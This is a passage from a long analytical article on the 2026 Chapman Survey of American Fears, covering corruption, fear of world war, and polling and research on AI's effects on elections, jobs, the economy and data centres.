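The three lower items ranked below terrorist attacks, so at most 47.3% of respondents were afraid of each. AI still accounted for at least a fifth of the 25 most common fears. Respondents answered before local opposition to data centres hardened later in the year, as Marketplace's correspondent David Brancaccio pointed out, so the environmental item may not reflect how people felt by the time Chapman published the results in October.

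Bader, the survey's founder, concluded that Americans were worried about AI's effect on the political system and the economy as well as on their jobs. In the same statement, which Tangermann quoted, Bader predicted that these concerns would remain an important part of national debate for years. Seth Benzell, who teaches business and economics at Chapman, similarly said that fears about AI went well beyond automation and lost jobs, according to Madata.GR's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στους δέκα μεγαλύτερους φόβους των Αμερικανών για πρώτη φορά* (2026), a Greek news report.

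The answers support both claims as descriptions of April 2026. They don't show that people had only recently begun to worry about AI's effects on politics and the economy, because no earlier wave of the survey included questions about either.

Chapman also asked how people felt about several emerging technologies. According to Marketplace, respondents were more hopeful than worried about new ways of producing clean energy and about medical advances that would help people live longer. They were more worried than hopeful about genetically engineered babies, people forming romantic relationships with AI, and companies using technology to monitor employees. People's feelings about a technology seem to depend a good deal on its purpose. Experience also seems to matter, since regular users of AI were less afraid of its political effects than people who never used it.

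### Why corruption comes first

Corrupt government officials have topped the list in eleven surveys running, which means every one since 2015.

Corruption remained the top fear, though the share of people afraid of it went from 79.6% in January 2021 to 62.1% in 2022, 69.1% in 2025 and 61.1% in 2026. In 2025 it led the second-ranked fear, the serious illness of a loved one, by 10.2 points, according to Chapman University. In 2026 it led world war by only 3.1 points, so a different sample might have put world war first.

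In 2025, Steven Pfaff, the sociologist who studies fear of political corruption, told The Independent that majorities "across partisan lines" shared this fear. He said the team's analysis traced it to a belief that money has distorted politics and that powerful interests get what they want at the expense of voters and the public good.

This would help explain why the fear has stayed on top under Barack Obama, Joe Biden and both Trump administrations, because rich donors and lobbyists have influence whichever party is in power. The item's wording may also contribute. It names no party, office or kind of corruption, so a Democrat and a Republican can both choose "very afraid" while thinking of different officials.

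A University of Massachusetts Amherst poll of 1,000 people in late August gives some reason to think that this happens. UMass Poll's *Nearly All Americans Believe There is Corruption in the Federal Government* (2026) reports that broad majorities agreed that self-dealing, political favouritism and the abuse of democratic institutions count as corruption. Respondents disagreed about a president using federal agencies to investigate political opponents, because people applied a different standard to a president of their own party. 97% thought there was at least some corruption in the federal government, and about three-quarters thought there was "a great deal".

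The fall in Chapman's figure is harder to explain, because more Americans were coming to see their government as corrupt. Gallup found that 89% thought corruption was widespread in government in 2026, up from 79% a year earlier. Walker (2026), in *Nearly 9 in 10 Americans report widespread government corruption after Trump's return*, shows that this was the highest figure in a series that started at 59% in 2006. Over roughly the same year, the share of Chapman's respondents who feared corrupt officials fell by 8.0 points, more than the difference's margin of error of about 5 points.

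Both polls can be right, because Gallup asks what people believe and Chapman asks how afraid they are. People who have come to take corruption for granted may fear it less, or may be angry about it instead. Opinion could also have shifted between the polls, which took place at different times of year. Whatever lowered most of the other leading fears in 2026 may have lowered this one too.

Comparing Chapman's results by party would be a good way to investigate this, because Gallup's figures changed much more among Democrats than among Republicans. Williams (2026) reports in *More Americans than ever say government corruption is ‘widespread,’ poll finds* that the share of Democrats who thought corruption was widespread rose from 57% in 2024, Biden's last full year in office, to 76% in 2025 and 91% in 2026. Among Republicans, it was 87% in 2024 and 83% in 2026. If fear of corrupt officials also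 fell among Democrats over the past year, then belief and fear moved in opposite directions within the same group.

### The conflict with Iran and fear of a world war

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, according to the McCourtney Institute for Democracy's *One in three Americans worried about job loss or falling behind* (2026), so Chapman's respondents answered about one to two months later.

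Fear of the US becoming involved in another world war rose from sixth place in 2025 to second. Bader said that this fear had risen noticeably and that the recent conflict with Iran seemed to have affected how Americans felt about global conflict. Bader added that greater fear of biological warfare and terrorism might reflect the same general uncertainty.

The rise in rank overstates the change in fear of a world war. The share afraid of one rose 2.7 points, from 55.3% to 58%, and the margin of error on that difference is about 5 points. Even if the share had stayed at 55.3%, world war would still have ranked second in 2026, because every fear ranked above it in 2025 except corruption had fallen below that level.

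The other figures nevertheless provide some support for Bader's explanation. Eight of the ten leading fears of 2026 were also on the 2025 questionnaire, and world war was the only one to rise. The other seven fell by an average of 5.4 points. If fear of a world war had fallen by the same amount, it would have been at about 50%, so something seems to have kept it up. A war that had begun a few weeks earlier is an obvious candidate. The survey can't confirm this, though, since everyone answered after the attack and the previous wave was a year old.

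The evidence for a wider effect on fears of violence is much weaker. Biological warfare and terrorist attacks both returned to the top ten, where they had been in 2024, but fewer people feared them than in 2025. The share afraid of biological warfare fell from 52.3% in Chapman University's 2025 figures to 48.2%, and the share afraid of a terrorist attack fell from 49.9% to 47.3%. Those falls could be sampling error, but the figures show no increase.

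Fear of cyberterrorism also fell, which counts against a theory of general uncertainty. It stood at 55.9% in 2025 and missed the top ten in 2026, so it must have been at 47.3% or lower, a fall of at least 8.6 points. The 2026 questionnaire also included Iran using nuclear weapons, which Marketplace placed in the top 25 but not in the top ten. Respondents may have worried more about a regional war drawing in other powers than about any particular weapon or attack.

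The war might also have affected fears about money. The McCourtney Institute at Penn State University had finished a poll on economic worries shortly before the attack, and it warned readers that anxiety could have increased during the first three weeks of fighting. Still, fear of an economic or financial collapse fell in Chapman's survey, from 58.2% in 2025 to 50.6% in 2026.

### Fears that fell

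Ashley Wendell Kranjac, a sociologist at Chapman, cautioned that "the top 10 doesn't tell the full story" and said that many fears had risen in 2026 but many others had fallen. Tangermann gave air pollution and terrorist attacks as examples of fears that fewer people reported than before.

Terrorist attacks ranked tenth. The share of Americans afraid of them had dropped by 2.6 points, but terrorism moved up the list because other fears had dropped further. Readers who saw only the ranking, or Bader's comment about a rise, could wrongly conclude that Americans had become more afraid of terrorism.

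The top ten shows little of the rise in fears that Kranjac remarked on. The two AI items had no earlier figures, and only world war went up among the other eight, so most of the increases must have been further down the list.

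## The fear that AI will harm the political process

In 2026, 51.9% of respondents were afraid of AI "harming the political process", the third-ranked item. The wording did not specify what AI would do or who would be responsible, so these respondents may have had different things in mind, such as a faked video of a candidate, a chatbot that gets voting rules wrong, Russian propaganda, AI companies' donations, or a government that uses AI to watch its critics.

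The wording names AI as the source of the harm, although in most of these cases a person or organisation would be using it. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found much more worry about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humans. Chapman's respondents could express either worry with the same answer.

### What respondents could have had in mind

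Faked recordings had been in the news for more than two years by April 2026. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged them to stay at home. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, though a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

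Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues (2025) asked about this harm separately in the *Carnegie California AI Survey*. Of the 1,601 California adults who answered in June and July 2025, 57% were "very concerned" about the influence of deepfakes and other AI-generated content in elections. Half were not confident that they could tell real from AI-generated information. People aged 65 and over were much more likely than those under 30 to worry about AI's effect on elections.

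Voters also object strongly to campaigns making such fakes. *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,568 likely voters, published in October 2026 by a foundation linked to the political consultants' trade association. In that survey, 95% thought it unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 93% still objected if the video was labelled as AI. Only 51% objected to campaigns using AI to write fundraising messages without disclosing it. In May 2026, 74% of respondents to Verasight's *MPSA 2026 Omnibus Survey* (2026) wanted campaigns to disclose their use of AI, though labelling a fake would apparently do little to make it acceptable.

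Chatbots can mislead voters without anyone intending it. After Biden left the presidential race in July 2024, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, wrongly told users that the deadline for changing the names on the ballot had passed in nine states. The chief election officials of five states wrote to X's owner, Elon Musk, to complain, and Grok began sending users with election questions to an official voting website.

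Few Americans trust chatbots on such subjects. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 adults in July and August, 7% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in what chatbots told them about the government, the lowest of the 15 sources listed. This distrust offers limited protection, because people don't always know when they are reading text written by AI. About four in ten of the likely voters in Greenwood's report had got election information from an AI-written search summary, and only about half of them realised AI had written it.

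Foreign governments have used the same tools. In August 2024 OpenAI banned a group of accounts that an Iranian operation had used to write articles and social media comments about the US presidential race. Some of the operation's social media accounts posed as progressives and others as conservatives. Most of the posts OpenAI found had few or no likes or shares.

A year later, 77% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they were concerned about AI's part in "political chaos caused by U.S. rivals". The poll covered 4,446 adults from 13 to 18 August 2025, according to GovTech's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* The phrase "political chaos" presents the outcome as a disaster, which probably raised the figure. Questions about foreign interference that did not mention AI or chaos drew less concern. In the AP-NORC poll, 48% were extremely or very concerned about foreign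 governments using social media to divide Americans before the midterms, and 35% about foreign governments tampering with votes or results.

AI companies also make political donations. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others set up a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group on the opposing side. Respondents who disliked this spending could also report it as a fear of corrupt officials, which Chapman University's *Key Findings Survey of America Fears 2025* (2025) linked to money in politics.

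Surveillance is less directly connected to elections, but people who expect the government to read their posts may stop protesting or speaking out. In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. In the Carnegie survey, 54% of Californians were "very concerned" about AI being used for government surveillance and data collection, and another 27% were "somewhat concerned". Majorities of both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%) opposed federal agencies using AI for decisions that affected them. Here too, Chapman's respondents could express their fear under another item, government tracking of personal data, which ranked eighth.

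### Why other polls give higher figures

A month before Chapman's survey, Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026) asked 1,591 adults from 2 to 4 March how likely it was that political content created by AI would spread misleading information about the coming elections. Eighty-five percent answered "likely" or "very likely", a far larger majority than in Chapman's survey.

This does not conflict with Chapman's 51.9%, since people can expect AI to spread falsehoods without being afraid of the result. Some may think that politicians already spread many falsehoods, or trust themselves to recognize them. Reuters/Ipsos used a third measure, concern, which is milder than fear. The figures of 77%, 85% and 51.9% therefore do not show that alarm rose and then fell.

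The Marist poll also asked people to name the biggest threat to safe and secure elections, without mentioning AI. Twenty-six percent chose misleading information, down from 35% in January 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Over the same period, the share choosing voter fraud rose from 24% to 33% and voter suppression from 16% to 24%, while foreign interference fell from 15% to 8%. Almost everyone expected AI to spread misinformation, but a smaller share than in 2020 considered misinformation the biggest threat to elections.

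### Experiments on persuasion by chatbots

Two large studies published in December 2025 tested whether a chatbot can change people's political views by talking to them. One, by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, studied the 2024 US presidential race. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 participants each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Lin and colleagues instructed the chatbot to remain polite and factual and to fit its arguments to the participant's stated preferences.

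Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and roughly a third of the change remained a month later. The chatbots had more effect on people who initially opposed the candidate. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. These points measure support rather than votes, so someone whose support for Harris went from 20 to 24 would almost certainly still have voted for Trump.

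Views moved further when the team ran a similar experiment on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. The effects reached double digits, presumably because fewer people had firm opinions on it.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study in Britain, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults talked with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

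The average conversation lasted nine minutes, and the average effect was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. For one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month.

The study also tested what made the chatbots persuasive, and some commonly feared factors had small effects. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than one point, and training it with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence worked better, making it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

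Training for persuasion also increased the effect. The team built a second model to predict how persuasive each reply would be. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a far larger commercial model. A campaign or foreign agency would not need access to the best models to achieve the same effect.

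The more persuasive chatbots also made more false claims. In the most persuasive settings, 29.7% of their factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, though, since telling one model to make up information did not make it more convincing. Models that made many claims were more persuasive and got more of those claims wrong.

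Later work has strengthened the case that AI is good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extended the research from opinions to behaviour.

It is harder to know how much of this would persist outside an experiment. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of real political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote, far below 9.4 points. But Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word message instead. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points, or 41%, more than reading its message did, which implies that the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points. Campaigns have been showing voters short written arguments for centuries without such results, so much of the gap between the chatbots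 and real advertising probably comes from the experiment itself. Participants had agreed to pay attention, heard only one side, and gave their opinions on policy issues immediately afterwards.

The participants in Lin's study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out. It is unclear whether AI would be more or less persuasive outside the study. Knowing might have put participants on their guard, in which case a chatbot that hid its purpose could be more persuasive. But at home, most people who dislike being lobbied would probably close the chat.

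### AI in real elections

The 2024 elections gave little support to the fear that fakes would swamp the campaign. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, later said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. Biden easily won the New Hampshire primary despite the calls, even though his supporters had to write in his name. The fakes may still have had an effect, since fact-checkers see only part of what circulates and some people who received the calls may have stayed at home.

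Greenwood describes a "sudden explosion" in campaigns' use of AI during the election cycle leading up to the midterms of 3 November 2026, for jobs such as drafting fundraising appeals and making advertisements. Gettysburg Connection's *AI deepfakes are a growing concern in 2026 political campaigns* reports that campaigns and outside groups were making everything from joke images to realistic scenes of candidates doing things they had never done.

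Vote counts alone can't show whether any of this changed a result, because nobody knows how people would have voted without it. Researchers would need something closer to an experiment. For example, a campaign could send AI messages to a random half of its list and use public voting records to compare turnout in the two halves. Polls could then help show whether the messages also changed which candidate people chose.

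In Greenwood's report, 11% of likely voters had used an AI tool for election information at some point in the cycle. If all of them had had conversations as persuasive as those in Lin's experiment, and every chatbot had favoured the same party, the 3-point effect would have moved average support by very roughly 0.3 points on the 100-point scale (0.11 × 3). The real effect was probably much smaller, since people mostly ask chatbots for information and the chatbots were not all campaigning for one side. AI search summaries reached more people, about four in ten, so a consistent error or slant in those might matter more, but the experiments did not test them.

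Influence campaigns continued during the 2026 election season. On 8 October OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian operation, which both combined ChatGPT with older methods. According to the cybersecurity news site The Record, the Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. Some of the operation's claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished under those names in about a dozen outlets. The operators' AI-written comments on social media drew little attention, as had those of the Iranian operation in 2024.

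These operations achieved the most when they relied on the credibility of a research centre or a news outlet. AI made the documents and articles cheaper to produce, but large numbers of comments from unknown accounts achieved little. OpenAI can describe only what people do with its own products, so its report would not have included a similar operation that used a freely available model.

The main reason for thinking the danger is exaggerated is that most people avoid political argument when they can. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said they had felt the need to limit how much news about government and politics they took in. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that many people would sit through long, fact-filled conversations with a political chatbot outside a study. Voters also hear from the other side, which could use the same tools, and many have made up their minds long before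 a campaign begins.

People who take the danger more seriously make several good points. A shift of a few tenths of a percentage point can decide a close race, and control of Congress can depend on a handful of such races. Participants in the British study averaged seven turns of conversation, though they needed only two to be paid, so people may find discussing politics with AI less tedious than it sounds. The audience is also growing. According to AP-NORC, the share of adults who got information about the government from a chatbot at least daily rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026.

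AI can also harm the political process without changing anyone's vote. Once voters know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on tape can claim that a real recording is fake. An official can use AI to search for critics, and a company can spend heavily to defeat a legislator, without relying on persuasive chatbots. There is little evidence that AI had decided a national election in the United States by the time of Chapman's survey, but respondents may have had these other harms in mind.

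### Fear of AI or distrust of politics

Part of the 51.9% might reflect distrust of politics more than concern about AI. Corrupt officials were the top fear in the same survey, and people who already think the political process is corrupt may fear almost anything that could make it worse.

Political distrust was widespread that spring. According to Marist, the share of Americans confident that their state or local government would run a fair election fell from 76% in October 2024 to 66% in March 2026. The Daily Beast's *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Voters' Election Fears Under Trump Revealed* (2026) reports that a Gallup survey of more than 23,000 adults, begun on 24 April, found 67% concerned about political leaders pressuring election officials to change results. In the AP-NORC poll, more people were extremely or very concerned about the federal government tampering with the midterm results (46%)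 than about a foreign government doing so (35%). *Americans Lead World in Viewing Politics as Risk to Safety* (Vigers, 2026) reports that one in ten Americans named politics as the greatest risk to their daily safety, a share no other country exceeded.

Neither Marketplace nor Tangermann gave a party breakdown of Chapman's AI items, but *Americans are increasingly worried about voting, new poll shows* (Loffman, 2026) gives one for Marist's question about AI and misinformation. Most other worries about elections divide the parties sharply. In the month of Chapman's survey, Reuters (2026) found such a divide over whether non-citizens cast large numbers of fraudulent ballots, a claim that the evidence does not support. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows that general views of AI also differ by party.

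| Belief, 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI political content is likely to spread misinformation (Loffman, March) | 86% | 88% | 81% |
| Voter fraud is likely (Marist Poll, March) | 32% | 45% | 70% |
| Eligible or not, some people will be turned away at the polls (Marist Poll, March) | 74% | 47% | 47% |
| Non-citizens cast large numbers of fraudulent ballots (Reuters, April) | 18% | 38% | 82% |
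| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 45% | 29% |

Democrats and Republicans differ by five points on AI misinformation, which is within the margin of error of about 7 points for a difference between the two groups. The expectation that AI will mislead voters does not seem to be part of either party's usual complaint about elections. Fear of corrupt officials also crosses party lines, so the pattern fits general distrust of politics better than partisan suspicion. It also looks less like opinion on AI in general, which worries Democrats far more than Republicans.

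This only weakly supports the idea that the item measures distrust. When 85% of people agree with something, there is little room for the parties to differ. YouGov's "very serious" is a stricter test, so it leaves plenty of room for a difference. Marist also asked about likelihood, and Democrats and Republicans who expect the same thing may not be equally afraid of it.

Chapman's own results weakly suggest that the words "political process" did not draw in many people who were indifferent to AI. If they had, the item might have scored far above the one on AI hurting the economy, but the gap was 2.2 points. Many Americans also fear for the economy, though, so mentioning it could have had a similar effect.

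The published totals only set limits on how many respondents had both fears. Corrupt officials frightened 61.1% of respondents, and AI's effect on politics frightened 51.9%. These shares add up to 113%, so at least 13% of respondents must have feared both, and at most 51.9% did. Chapman has each respondent's answers to both items, so it could calculate the exact figure. The most useful group to examine would be people who were not afraid of corrupt officials. If close to half of them still feared AI's effect on politics, distrust could not explain much of the result.

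A fuller analysis would compare how closely the political item correlates with fear of corruption and with the other AI items. It would have to adjust for people who say they are afraid of nearly everything, which Chapman could do using answers about unrelated fears, such as heights or animals. A strong correlation with fear of corruption would still not prove that distrust had caused the fear of AI, because someone might distrust officials partly over their dealings with AI companies.

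Chapman could get clearer evidence by asking a random half of its respondents about AI harming the political process and the other half about, say, social media harming it. If about the same share of each half were afraid, the AI question would be measuring Americans' views of their politics more than their views of AI.

Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in federal agencies' information about the government fell by 30 points in AP-NORC's polls, while the share of Republicans rose by 22. If fear of AI's political effects shifts between the parties in the same way the next time the White House changes party, it probably depends a good deal on who is in power.

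## Fears for the economy, jobs, the environment and relationships

Respondents to the 2026 survey rated three economic fears that are easy to confuse: AI hurting the economy, AI replacing people at work, and an economic or financial collapse from any cause.

| Item | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic or financial collapse | 58.2% (3rd) | 50.6% (5th, tied) |
| AI hurting the economy | Not asked | 49.7% (7th) |
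| AI replacing people in the workforce | 49.2% (17th) | 47.3% or lower (in the top 25) |

The 2025 figures come from Chapman University. The 47.3% limit is the share for terrorist attacks, the tenth-ranked fear.

### What "hurting the economy" could mean

The wording doesn't specify how AI would hurt the economy or how badly. Respondents may have thought of mass layoffs, rising electricity bills, a few companies collecting most of the country's wealth, or a crash in technology shares that wipes out retirement savings. Anything from a mild slowdown to a depression would count as hurting the economy.

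More respondents feared economic collapse than feared AI hurting the economy, but the gap was only 0.9 percentage points, or about 11 people in a sample of 1,221. Collapse sounds much more frightening, since it is a disaster by definition and respondents could attribute it to any cause, including debt, war or AI. Naming a cause may make a danger easier to picture. Chapman's 2015 items on robots and AI similarly scored higher when they named a use or a consequence.

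Respondents may also have thought a collapse unlikely but expected AI to do at least some harm. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports that 45% of respondents to a February Economist/YouGov poll thought AI's effects on the US economy would be negative, 17% thought they would be positive, and 24% expected equal amounts of both. Pessimists outnumbered optimists in every age group, race, education level and party.

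That 45% is close to Chapman's 49.7%, but expecting harm is different from fearing it, so the two groups may not be the same people.

Many Americans are pessimistic about the economy for reasons unrelated to AI. More than half expect it to be weaker in 2050 than today, according to Pew Research Center (2026). This pessimism might make people more willing to agree that AI will do harm. But fear of an economic collapse fell by 7.6 points between 2025 and 2026, so a general rise in economic fears does not explain why the new AI item ranked seventh.

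The shares of respondents who feared collapse and who feared that AI would hurt the economy add up to 100.3%, so between 0.3% and 49.7% of respondents had both fears. A very large overlap would suggest that most people who feared AI's effect on the economy were already anxious about the economy.

Fear of AI replacing workers is also distinct. A company that replaces its clerks with software may earn more, and the country's total output may rise while the clerks look for work. A person can therefore consistently fear for workers but not for the economy, or fear a stock market crash and think most jobs are safe. At least 2.4% of respondents (49.7 minus 47.3) must have been afraid of AI hurting the economy but not of AI replacing people at work. The true share is probably much higher, because that minimum assumes that everyone who feared for jobs also feared for the economy.

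### Benzell's argument that the fears go beyond jobs

Chapman economist Seth Benzell said Americans' fears about AI are much broader than lost jobs and concern its effects on society, politics and the economy as a whole, according to Madata.GR. On Marketplace, David Brancaccio similarly contrasted the old complaint about robots taking jobs with a newer worry about whole systems.

The ranking supports them, since the items on politics and the economy both finished well above the one on jobs. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly review of the field, also supports them. The Independent's *Anxiety about implications of AI is rapidly in the US* (2026) summarised the Index in the same month as Chapman's survey. The Index found that the public worried mainly about jobs, the economy, elections and relationships, and less about a theoretical superintelligence. Chapman's five AI items cover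 all four subjects and add the environment.

Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* reports, however, that job loss and economic displacement were by far the most common theme when people described in their own words how AI would change things over the next five years. About one in five of those who answered mentioned AI replacing workers, automating jobs or concentrating wealth among the technology's owners.

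Jobs also ranked first in a much larger survey by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that 64% of the 51,993 Americans surveyed in late 2025 named job loss as a top fear, 56% named becoming mentally dependent on AI, and 52% named misinformation, so many people must have named more than one fear.

These results are compatible with Benzell's argument. People answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, and for many that is work. When they are given a list like Chapman's, they also consider harms they might never have brought up. Benzell is right that large numbers of Americans say they fear those other harms when asked, but it doesn't follow that they think about them often.

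Worry about jobs may also account for much of the fear for the economy. To most people, a bad economy means that work is hard to find and pay is low, so a respondent who was thinking only of layoffs could have chosen "very afraid" for both items. Chapman could test this by asking people who fear for the economy to describe what they think AI would do to it.

### What Americans expect to happen to jobs

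Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The share expecting more jobs was 5% in both years, while the share expecting little difference fell from 14% to 10%. In 2026, 14% were unsure. From 22 to 28 June, Pew surveyed 3,488 adults.

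The largest change was among the youngest adults:

| Age | Expected fewer jobs, 2024 | Expected fewer jobs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% |

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found a similar rise over a single year. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce US jobs over the next ten years rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, having been 75% before 2025. It rose from 62% to 75% among adults under 30 and from 75% to 84% among those aged 45 to 59. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI would create jobs fell from 14% to 5%.

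More people expected losses within ten years than within 20. This may be because the two polls used different samples and wording, and because Pew's figures include people who said they were not sure.

A CBS News poll of 2,064 adults in mid-May also found that most Americans, young and old, expected fewer jobs. Younger people were somewhat less likely to expect this, and CBS suggested that this might be because they were more familiar with AI. Pew's results fit that explanation poorly, because the least pessimistic group in June was people over 65, who tend to use new technology less than the young.

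Fewer people worry about their own jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports that 41% of those with jobs were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The share was 50% among Democrats, 41% among independents and 32% among Republicans. About six in ten American adults have a job, so 41% of workers is roughly a quarter of all adults, compared with the 71% who expect the country to lose jobs.

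The gap was much smaller in Chapman's 2025 results, in which 49.2% were afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce and 44.6% were afraid of being unemployed. The second figure excludes respondents who said unemployment didn't apply to them. Some workers may believe that AI will replace people in other occupations but not in theirs, though some of them must be wrong if job losses are as widespread as most Americans expect.

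People also think AI could cost them money in ways other than losing their jobs. *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"* (김, 2026), a Korean news report, describes a CNN poll of 1,206 American adults on 16 and 17 September, in which 48% expected AI to hurt their own finances and 18% expected it to help. A retired person might expect harm because of electricity prices, the value of a pension fund, or a grandchild who can't find work.

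### Evidence on employment and output

Research published in 2026 somewhat supports the fear for young workers, but offers much less support for the fear of mass unemployment. In August the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published a study whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A job is exposed if AI can do many of its tasks, as in computer programming or customer service.

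A gap of 19% is serious for someone leaving university with a programming degree, but people in their early twenties in a limited set of occupations are a small part of the workforce, so national employment figures could still look healthy. The result also fits the opinion polls, in which adults under 30 became pessimistic about jobs faster than almost any other group, though they may have been reacting to news stories as much as to their own job searches.

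It is harder to show that AI caused the gap. The cause could be something else that hit the same occupations at the same time, such as technology companies cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. A general slump in hiring would not be enough to explain the gap, because it should affect exposed and unexposed jobs alike.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring in Canada, the news site Head Topics reported in November. Hiring of young people had fallen there too, but it had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to some other cause. The finding doesn't refute the Stanford study, which covered a different country and measured employment rather than hiring. It does show that a weak job market for young people could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI.

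Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economic adviser, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, by about 0.3%.

That is a small gain from what Furman expects to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in US history, mainly because most of the money is spent on imports. GDP counts only what a country makes itself, so if a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on equipment from abroad, it directly adds $30 million to US output. Furman put the gain at about 0.6% when he included the stock market boom that accompanied the construction. He called the signs that AI was making workers more productive "debatable and not large".

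By late 2026, AI had probably made the American economy slightly larger. Respondents who feared that it would hurt the economy could still be right, because the question was about fear, and people usually fear what may happen in the future. Also, GDP measures total output rather than how it is shared, so it can rise while many households do worse.

The boom also creates a risk, because if investors lost confidence in AI, construction would slow, share prices would fall, and the country could lose much of the 0.6% it had gained. That loss alone would be far from a collapse, but a crash could cost much more if the companies building data centres had borrowed heavily and couldn't repay their lenders. A respondent with this in mind could reasonably have reported fearing both that AI would hurt the economy and that there would be a financial collapse.

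### Data centres and the environment

The fear of AI hurting the environment ranked just below the fear of high medical bills, which was 18th. The most visible environmental issue is data centres, which are buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and many use water to cool the computers.

Americans were already inclined to oppose data centres near their homes before Chapman's survey. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* gives results from February and March, broken down by party:

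| New data centres in your area | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 49% | 57% | 54% | 38% |
| Support | 21% | 17% | 16% | 28% |

Opponents also felt more strongly. Of all respondents, 31% strongly opposed new data centres and 7% strongly supported them. Another 30% neither supported nor opposed them.

김 reports that 87% of respondents to the CNN poll in September were concerned about the growing construction of data centres for AI. This does not show a rise from 49%, because the CNN results divide everyone into the concerned (87%) and the excited (13%), with no middle group, and few people are excited about data centres. Someone can also be concerned about data centres across the country without opposing a particular one.

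Local votes offer better evidence of how strongly people feel, because they have consequences. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to CNBC. They sided against the data centres in nearly every one, the news site Political Wire reported. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

A measure usually reaches the ballot because a company wants to build nearby or because residents have organised against it, so voters in these places had more reason to object than most Americans and were not a random sample of the country. Still, such one-sided results in ten states suggest that opposition extended beyond a few activists.

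Opponents of the data centres cited utility bills as well as water use and air pollution, according to the news organisation Capital B. A person who votes against a data centre because they expect to pay more for electricity is worried about money, and in Chapman's survey they might have reported a fear of AI hurting the economy rather than the environment. The votes are therefore clearer evidence that people dislike data centres than that they fear for the environment.

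### Companions and personal relationships

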